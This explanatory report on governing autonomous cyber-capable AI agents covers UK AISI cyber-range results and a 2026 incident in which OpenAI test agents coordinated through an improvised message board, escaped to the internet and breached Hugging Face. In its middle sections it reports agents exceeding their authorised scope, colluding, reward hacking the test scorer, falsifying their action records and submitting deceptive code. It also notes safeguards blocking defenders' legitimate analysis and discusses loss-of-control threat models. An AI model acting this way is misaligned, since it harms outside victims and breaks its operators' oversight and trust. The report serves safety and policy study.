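# Governing AI Agents That Act on Their Own: The Case for Collective and International Management

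## What makes an AI agent autonomous and cyber-capable

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with tools, such as running code or using the internet, without a person approving each step. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and companies use them to write software, answer customers and look after computer networks. Governing agents means deciding what they may do, monitoring them and stopping them when they go wrong. The companies that build agents have done most of this work so far, but in 2026 governments and international bodies began to claim a share of it. Agents being tested had broken into the systems of real organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face, and by December British government testers had seen two models take over a well-secured corporate network in a simulation without human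 guidance.

### Agents, chatbots, scripts and worms

Definitions of "agent" differ in their details. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a typical one, in which agents perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools to reach specific goals and adapt to changing inputs. The article reserves "agentic AI" for a group of coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a single agent can often start copies of itself to share the work.

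Agents resemble some older kinds of software. A chatbot produces text, and a bad answer does no damage until a person acts on it. An automated script acts, but only through steps a programmer wrote in advance, so it fails if someone has moved the file it needs. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is most like an agent out of control. The Morris worm of 1988 infected about a tenth of the computers on the internet within a day, without anyone approving its steps. But a traditional worm can use only the methods programmed into it, so it stops spreading once defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits, while an agent can look for others.

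The same model can sit behind a chatbot and behind an agent. The tools and permissions that people attach to it make the difference.

### Degrees of autonomy

An AI system can help install a security update, or patch, on a company's server with varying degrees of autonomy. With the least autonomy, the administrator asks the system what to do, reads the command it proposes, runs it herself and reports the result. Because she approves every action, the system is closer to a chatbot than to an agent. With more autonomy, the system reads the software maker's notice, sets up a copy of the server, installs the patch there, finds that the payroll program no longer starts, fixes the settings and tries again. It asks her only before it changes the live server. With the most autonomy, the system acts on an instruction she gave months ago to keep the servers up to date, and she learns about the patch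 only if she reads the log.

At each level, the agent makes more decisions between human checks, so a mistake can go further before anyone catches it. Suppose the company's firewall blocks the download. An administrator who approves every command would see the proposal to open the firewall and refuse. An agent with a standing instruction may open it because that serves the goal. This would be an out-of-scope action, meaning one the operator didn't authorise. Such actions can be far more serious. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its task more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

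The copy of the server in this example is a simple sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. Isolation also makes tests less realistic. AISI once gave agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real targets. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of those tests.

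### How testers measure cyber capability

A cyber-capable system can find and use security weaknesses in computer systems with little or no human help. Defenders want this ability as much as attackers do, because an agent has to recognise the weaknesses in a server to patch it well. Developers can also create it unintentionally. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees attack skills increasingly emerging as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming.

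The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. Each challenge isolates one skill, but a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests this longer process with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from a starting foothold.

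One of these ranges, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results show little more than an ability to attack small, weakly defended networks.

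AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task in a set of narrower cyber exercises would take a human expert, having timed real experts on over a third of them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a given rate, such as 80%. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which means growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which means growing by a factor of nearly six a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend.

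This set of tasks can't show how much faster the trend has become, because only six of them take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under a tight cap on the amount of text it could process. The 4.7-month figure for the period before Mythos is more reliable. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and data from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software tasks, imply 4.2 months.

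### The December 2026 results

AISI responded with harder ranges. On 1 December it published results from the hardest, a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted entry point. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would take over the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

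The models started on one machine, with a network connection but no login details. Their only instruction was to recover the stored password data of the top administrator account in the company's research division. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Headlines reported the fastest run, which took five hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

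Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattack requests in the public versions. The machines had automated protection, but there was no security team. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfigured router also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, a position AISI described as "assumed compromise". The experiment therefore tested what the models can do from inside a network but did not measure how often they would get in.

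The missing security team is probably the larger gap, since a competent team would have many chances to notice fifteen hours of trial and error. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts the point, cautioning in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, and he thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

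OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about its own product. GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical, the highest cyber rating under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for rating its models, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated High, one level down. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

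Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI said its December results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. Those results mainly concern novel attacks that a model develops when given a high-level goal. The evidence on finding unknown flaws in real systems is more mixed. Gooding describes flaws that GPT-6 Astra discovered autonomously in browser and operating-system software. But Irregular, an outside security firm that tested the model on real software and hardware, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the challenges graded Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none graded Elite.

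### Open-weight models

A company that serves a model from its own computers can refuse requests, monitor accounts and withdraw the model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These controls do not carry over to an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Anyone can run or alter such a model, remove its refusals and share copies that nobody can recall.

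Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, but the gap is narrowing. According to The Decoder, AISI measured a lag in cyber ability of six to 10 months during 2025, and by mid-2026 it had shrunk to four to seven months. Help Net Security reports that Haigh uses an estimate of four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. That projection assumes open models will repeat the recent jumps, which AISI's lag measurements cannot establish.

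### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

All these tests give the model a target and a place to work. In March 2026 researchers proposed the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for a system that would need neither human help nor a computing environment provided for it. It could run a whole campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. At a minimum, it must match what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million, which is about the level of a sophisticated criminal group. The definition requires both skill at attack and the ability to keep itself running by obtaining computing power, coordinating its copies and withstanding attempts to shut it down.

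A person could misuse such a system by deliberately causing harm with it. The system could also become a threat itself through loss of control, in which it acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it.

The researchers estimated that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They set the threshold at completing, with 50% reliability, a task that would take a human professional a month, or about 192 working hours. If agents can now complete tasks of *H* hours and that length doubles every *d* months, they will reach the threshold in *d* × log₂(192/*H*) months. The researchers did this calculation once with METR's software measurements and once with AISI's cyber measurements, using the eight-month doubling time from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* for the latter. The last column below repeats the calculation with the shorter doubling times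 that AISI published in May.

| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings needed | Original estimate | With newer doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 4.9 | End of 2028 (7 months) | Third quarter of 2027 (4.2 months) |
| Cyber tasks, mid-2025 | 1 h 20 min | 7.2 | Second quarter of 2030 (8 months) | Second quarter of 2028 (4.7 months) |

The 2030 date depends on a doubling time that AISI has since abandoned. The new dates are also rough, because they combine the shorter doubling times for 80% reliability with starting horizons for 50% reliability.

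The original calculation also made assumptions that newer data do not settle. These were that the trends would continue, that test exercises represent real campaigns well, and that a 50% success rate is good enough. Some steps in an intrusion allow only one try, however, and at 80% reliability the software horizon in the table falls from over six hours to 55 minutes. Raising the target from one month to six would add about 2.6 doublings. Fewer doublings would be needed if attackers can retry easily, because they then need only occasional success.

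The December results suggest that AI agents may meet the attack half of the definition sooner than the researchers supposed in March. The results do not measure the operational half, because AISI supplied the machines and computing power and nobody tried to shut the models down. A HACCA needs both abilities, so its arrival depends on whichever matures last. An estimate of 2030 now looks late for attack skills alone, but 2028 to 2030 is still a defensible guess for the complete system.

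### Who does the managing

Labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that develop the most capable models. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Irregular, test those models or investigate incidents. AI security institutes, such as AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, do comparable work inside governments. Regulators have legal powers to demand information, order changes and impose fines. International bodies such as the United Nations and the G20 bring states together but mostly lack the power to compel them.

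When a single company manages its AI, it sets and enforces its own rules. OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, applied it to Astra and trained the model to refuse. A lab can do this quickly and with full knowledge of the model, but its rules apply only to its own products. Collective management means that several labs, or labs together with evaluators and public authorities, follow common rules and check on one another. AISI's testing of Astra is one part of this, because it provides an outside check on a lab's own rating.

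International management requires states to accept obligations towards each other. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for something like this on 30 November 2026. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes his plan for a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027, under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check developers' risk management. No such agreement exists yet, but governments already cooperate. In July, AISI and CAISI published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment of an open-weight model that neither institute could have recalled.

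## What agents did outside their instructions in 2026

The case for managing AI agents collectively rests in large part on a series of incidents in 2026, when agents entered computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. The largest began inside OpenAI in May, with a note about a missing file. Two months later, without OpenAI's knowledge, its agents controlled parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for millions of developers.

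### How OpenAI's agents began to communicate

On 12 May, OpenAI was training several new research models, and one training task depended on a protein database file that the agent could not reach. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agent left a message in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied agents with software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI meant these agents to work in isolation, but it had given them a shared login for Artifactory. The next day, other agents began to find such notes and leave their own.

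The agents used this improvised message board to share what they learned about OpenAI's systems. By 26 May they had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed that some agents had unauthorized internet access. The team did nothing to shut the agents down, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

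A month later, on 26 June, agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A stronger response came only after the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the service offline and replaced it with a rebuilt version, which erased the message board. OpenAI reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker, JFrog, on 6 July and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July.

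OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board, although one team had seen it in May and responders had connected it to ExploitGym in June. The people who decided to restart the tests therefore lacked necessary information that others at the company already had.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service went online. That evening an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help, and a new message board grew up around the request. The best account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who examined the agents' messages and transcripts on behalf of METR and Redwood Research,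 an AI safety research organisation.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 that used the board between 8 and 13 July, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, but here it lacked the usual cyber safeguards.

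On 9 July the agents took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet, checked that they worked and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal confidential data, including credentials for the company's live systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon they ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time, and in under 13 hours they had gone from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

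By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder tampered with public models or datasets.

Some agents specialised in finding weaknesses and others in searching for credentials. A few acted as coordinators, assigning work and telling the rest when to wait. The coordination often failed, and OpenAI's records include complaints from agents whose work others had disrupted. Still, Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, no matter how long it ran. Some agents ran experiments to get information that would help the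 others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own test results.

The attack slowed before anyone at OpenAI had noticed it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

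When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role, it described the agents as "hyperfocused" on finding the solutions to a test. The METR and Redwood investigation suggests instead that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be marked.

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the weakness does not give access to the flag. The test's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40%. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct flag for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This share may be lower than the creators' figure because OpenAI's scoring accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these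 198.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags. They had also read the published paper describing ExploitGym, and predicted from it that an automated scorer would check whether they had used the intended weakness. They therefore looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, and sought data held by Hugging Face that might show how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without the attack.

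AI researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It often starts in training. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the research model.

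Many agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" but noted that it might still serve the goal. Another waited to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of 533 agents already active on the board, over 90% joined the attack. An essay in War on the Rocks describes agents that refused to take part in what one of them called "clearly infrastructure hacking".

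Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they succeeded in small tests. They were trying to fool the automated scorer, not OpenAI's staff. According to Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a misleading description.

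The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than these findings about motive. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They caught it making errors and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose. They also studied little from before 7 July or after 13 July, the end of the period OpenAI had set.

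### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face's own monitoring system, which uses AI to find suspicious patterns in security data, flagged the attack within about two days of the first breach on 11 July. Staff then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

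On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and an alert at 12:03 UTC flagged unusual activity around Artifactory. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after an agent had finally solved a challenge it had been set. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

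The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement and 70 days after the first message on the board.

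Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of research models. On 25 July it ended training and use of the model at the centre of the incident. It found one more version still running on 29 July.

OpenAI says a monitoring system it has since introduced, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI judged this after it knew what to look for. Better detection would also have solved only part of the problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company failed to act on warnings it did receive. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and investigators correctly identified the test and the message board.

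### Other incidents in 2026

The Australian government waited far longer than Hugging Face for an explanation. An agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government was told on 10 September, twelve weeks later. It is unclear from those dates alone how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from a decision not to tell the government sooner.

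Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The tests were misconfigured and let the models reach real systems.

| Date in 2026 | Victim | How the intrusion came to light | Delay before the victim was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Under 4 months, counted to public disclosure |
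| 18 June | Australian Medicare portal | The government received notice on 10 September | 12 weeks |
| 9 July | A customer's program on Modal | Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July | 4 days |
| 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own monitoring detected it | 9 days until OpenAI told it who was responsible |

The two short delays in the table depended on Hugging Face's security team, which found the intruder in its own systems and then warned Modal. Few organisations have comparable expertise in AI. A victim with weaker monitoring may learn of an intrusion only when the agent's operator discovers it and decides to tell them.

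When government testers at AISI ran a cyber test with internet access, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Wijk and colleagues note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards.

The behaviour may also become more common as models improve. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an attack reaches its victim through software the victim depends on. The simulations put no real system at risk and ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so the figures do not show how often Astra would do this for ordinary customers. Part of the increase may come from Astra's greater skill rather than a greater readiness to leave its task.

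OpenAI re-ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products, and found that the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own products. They also provide little reassurance about research models, which labs often run without those protections.

More cases have come to light since October. On 3 November, Nguyen and colleagues counted at least a dozen further cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or the companies themselves had disclosed. They also cite an NBC News story about OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website as a sign that the public record is still incomplete. If so, any total for 2026 is a minimum and depends heavily on which companies have searched their records and chosen to publish.

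### Misuse, accident, negligence or loss of control

These terms overlap because they describe different aspects of an incident. Misuse and accident differ in whether a person intended the harm. Negligence means that the people in charge failed to take the care that known risks required. Loss of control means that the operators could not stop or correct the system in time. The same incident can therefore be an accident, a result of negligence and a loss of control.

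Nothing published about the Hugging Face incident suggests misuse. OpenAI told its agents to attack software, but only the practice targets in the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The incident was an accident in that nobody wanted it to happen.

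There is strong evidence that OpenAI was negligent in the everyday sense. It might be excused for missing the significance of a few odd notes in May. But by 5 July it had received two alarms, had seen agents use Artifactory to get around its controls, and had found that they had taken over the service. Two days later, it restarted the tests with the same kind of agents and the same impossible tasks. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Several American authorities are now investigating whether its conduct also meets a legal standard of negligence.

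The agents clearly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but it is harder to say whether the company lost control. Staff began stopping the tests within six hours of the alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI's account of the shutdown describes no resistance from the agents. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable.

That argument gives too little weight to what OpenAI knew. For eight days after the breach, OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know it needed to. Its one earlier attempt at a fix, rebuilding Artifactory, had kept them off the internet for less than two days. OpenAI did lose control, though only temporarily, and this was much less serious than a system defeating an attempt to shut it down.

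The UN's scientific panel on AI reached a compatible judgement in a September 2026 brief, which called the incident an early warning of loss of control. OpenAI itself has called it a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get. The evidence that it was a major warning is stronger than the evidence that it may be the last. The incident shows that agents can coordinate a serious attack without human direction, but not whether the next failure will be worse or whether anyone will catch it in time.

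The other cases are harder to classify because less is known about them. Anthropic's breaches look like accidents that better preparation would have prevented, since the company had set up the tests incorrectly. AISI took a known risk to make its test realistic. In the Medicare case, whatever led the agent to enter the portal, the twelve-week delay itself caused harm because the government could not protect a system it did not know was exposed.

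### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions. OpenAI chose the goals, loosened the safeguards and restarted the tests, and calling the agents rogue makes the results of those choices seem like mysterious machine behaviour. They warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour risk making the company's defence for it. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

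This complaint also has a commercial side, because a company that says its agents escaped by themselves can appear less careless and advertise how powerful its models are. In its first statement, OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" and said it involved "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, described the statement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

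The critics' timeline of missed warnings, which comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, is the most persuasive part of their case. Some of their other claims are weaker. They write that OpenAI's tests allowed agents to access the open web, but OpenAI says that ExploitGym gave the agents no direct access and that they got out through a previously unknown flaw. The critics also apply METR's count of 1,200 agents to the June message board, but the count is for the one that agents set up in July. These errors make the incident look more like simply a result of permissive settings than it was.

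Their account also does not easily explain what the agents did once they were out. No manager at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face or instructed agents to sacrifice their own test results for the group. The essay in War on the Rocks describes this better. It warns against attributing loyalty or malice to the agents, and points out that a system trained to score well may hide a shortcut simply because hiding it helps its score. On this view, the agents could be dangerous without rebelling, and people remain responsible for training them and letting them run.

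These agents were doing much of what their training had rewarded, so "rogue" is a poor word for their behaviour because it suggests they broke with that training. Bad management at OpenAI cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's models also broke into real organisations, and agents exceeded their instructions at AISI, a public body with no product to sell and a mandate to test models safely.

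## The argument that no company or state can manage this alone

People who call governing AI agents a community effort can mean at least four things: open collaboration among developers and defenders, coordination among labs, a wider process that includes civil society, or agreement among states. Many people want more than one of these, but the proposals can conflict because some would widen access to powerful models and others would restrict it.

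### Who counts as the community

In a statement that OpenAI published with its first account of the attack, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". He wanted open collaboration, done in public, with AI available to every defender. The Indian Express' *‘Unprecedented event’: Hugging Face CEO demands answers from OpenAI* reports that he then asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces (the records of what they did), build more tools for defenders and give $100 million worth of computing power to the Hugging Face community.

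In *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, Hugging Face praised some OpenAI safety tools because users can inspect their reasoning and change the policies they apply. It regretted that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems remain closed. The community here is anyone who can download the tools, and it governs by examining and altering them.

On 27 July the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and more than 30 other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open tools for AI safety and cybersecurity. Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*, notes that Google and OpenAI stayed out of the alliance, although both supported an open letter against restricting open-weight models as a category. Anthropic did not join the alliance or support the letter.

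Delangue has a commercial interest in openness. His company hosts open models, and in September Nvidia announced a deal to buy it for $12.93 billion. He also worries less about existential risk than many of his opponents do. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that in November he put the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe close to zero.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of coordination among labs. He wants the leading companies to slow development together. By early August the two camps each had an open letter, one on the importance of open-weight models and one calling for control over the pace of AI development (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

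Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued in a 2025 essay that industry, government and civil society must manage agents together, and that fragmentary efforts "can only be ineffective". Partnership on AI, the non-profit behind *Agents of Change*, works with people from several sectors and calls its programme "truly a team effort". Not all civil society groups are as enthusiastic about collaboration. J.B. Branch of the American advocacy group Public Citizen said in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the Hugging Face incident should end the "illusion" that voluntary industry initiatives can replace government.

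Andy Burnham intends his Manchester Compact to be an agreement among states. SIPRI's researchers also want existing international talks on AI to address how agents affect one another.

These aims conflict most clearly in the debate over the FRONTIER Act, an American bill that would place safety duties on large AI developers. Some critics fear a regulator could use it against open models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, replies that no law can both let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic cyber risks. He is right if open models can do catastrophic damage, because a blanket exemption would cover the dangerous ones too. To defend the exemption, Delangue's side has to show that wide access strengthens defenders more than it strengthens attackers.

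### The five premises

The case for managing agents collectively, in any of these forms, rests on five premises:

1. Agents harm outsiders who did not choose the risk.
2. No single party sees the whole of a campaign that agents carry out.
3. Other developers, including those who publish open-weight models, reach similar abilities within months.
4. Agents, servers and victims lie in different countries.
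5. A party that restrains itself alone bears the cost without removing the risk.

If all five premises hold, no company or state can manage the risk alone. This explains why people look to collective arrangements, but it doesn't show that those would work, since a badly designed one could also fail.

### Harm to outsiders

When a decision harms people who had no part in it, economists call that harm an externality. OpenAI chose to run its July tests, and it reports that the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked. Hugging Face bore most of the damage. The agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, whose owners had no part in the tests.

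A lab that counts only its own losses will take too few precautions. Suppose that isolating a test properly costs $2 million in equipment and delay, and averts expected losses of $1 million to the lab and $10 million to others. Society as a whole gains $9 million from the precaution, but the lab loses $1 million.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The newspaper had seen the warnings, and unnamed employees said the company added no further protections.

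More care would have reduced the risk to outsiders but not eliminated it. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

Still, externalities are common, and dealing with them rarely requires an international body. A government can make a factory pay for its pollution or limit what it emits, and it could treat a lab the same way. Harm to outsiders is therefore a good reason not to let a lab alone decide what precautions to take, but it is not a reason to involve several states.

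Existing law may not yet hold a company responsible when its agents hack a system on their own. Security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that hacking offences depend on a person knowingly breaking into a system, which is hard to apply to a company whose agents chose the target. OpenAI delayed training runs and accepted slower research while it tightened its controls, but it did so after the attack.

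### Sight of the whole campaign

In 2025 Anthropic reported a hacking campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, by a group it called GTG-1002 and judged to be backed by the Chinese state. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* explains how the group avoided notice. People set the objectives, and an automated layer around Anthropic's Claude model broke the work into thousands of small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password. Each job looked like routine security work, and the intrusion could be recognised only from the sequence of jobs.

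Irregular warns that a more capable group than GTG-1002 could split an attack across several companies' AI models, so that each company would see only a fragment of it. GTG-1002 is not known to have done this, and Anthropic could reconstruct its campaign because the group relied so heavily on one model. Irregular, which sells testing of the kind it recommends, wants labs, large companies and governments to share information about suspicious patterns.

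The Hugging Face attack is better evidence that knowledge of an incident can be divided between companies. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know there was a victim, while Hugging Face knew it was under attack but not whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face had only its own half of the evidence, but it still locked the agents out. A company can often stop an attack it only partly understands, but it needs other people's records to learn where the attack came from. Other victims need its records to learn that they are at risk. The premise is strong for tracing attacks and warning people, but weaker for defence.

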